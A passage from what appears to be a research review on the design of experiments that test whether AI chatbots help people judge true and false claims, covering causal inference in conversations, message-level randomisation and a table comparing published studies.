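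Breaking news poses a related problem, because it may be that nobody knows yet whether a claim is true. Researchers could collect judgements immediately and score them months later, when the facts are clearer.

### Every conversation is different

Everyone who reads a written fact check gets the same text, but no two people have the same conversation with a chatbot. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll trades insults. Random assignment shows the effect of giving people the rude chatbot, but not the effect of a rude conversation, because the participants helped determine how rude each conversation became.

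Rani and colleagues' correlations between guiding questions and accuracy have the same problem, because thoughtful people may have led the chatbot to ask more of them. To test whether people learn from the questions, researchers should randomly assign some people to a chatbot that asks guiding questions and others to one that gives answers, then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who ignored the questions.

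Even that comparison has limits, since a chatbot that asks questions may also write shorter messages or offer fewer facts. Researchers could get a more precise answer by randomising single messages. At a chosen point in each conversation, the system would write both a question and a direct answer, then send one at random. This would measure what Fresh and Shin define as the effect of changing a message while holding the earlier conversation fixed.

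When a study assigns the chatbot a wrong verdict on purpose, some users will argue it out of that verdict, and some chatbots will abandon it on their own, as GPT-4o sometimes did when Costello and colleagues told it to argue truthfully for a conspiracy theory. Researchers should still count these conversations under the verdict they assigned. Dropping them would remove many of the users who were best at catching errors, and the remaining users would look more deferential than people in general.

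### What the main experiments had

None of the experiments in the last table deliberately varied the share of true claims, and none assigned errors at random on both true and false claims.

| Experiment | True and false claims | Group without AI | Search group | Errors assigned at random | Later unaided test on new claims | Graded ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-3.5 fact checks | 20 and 20 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
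| He and colleagues, GPT-5.1 chatbots | 4 and 4 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Luettgau and colleagues, political research | 8 and 8 per topic | Unresearched topics instead | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Costello and colleagues, debunking (2024) | Nearly all false | Unrelated chat instead | No | No | No, same theory only | Yes |
| Costello and colleagues, arguing both sides (2026) | Nearly all false | No | No | Almost only on false claims | No | Yes |
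| Proma and colleagues, small networks | 1 and 2 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rani and colleagues, month-long study | 2 and 2 per test | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jaidka and colleagues, three countries | Few or no true items | Yes | Links to sources instead | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues, briefing without an assistant | 7 and 13 | Yes | No | Not applicable | No, tested at once | Yes |
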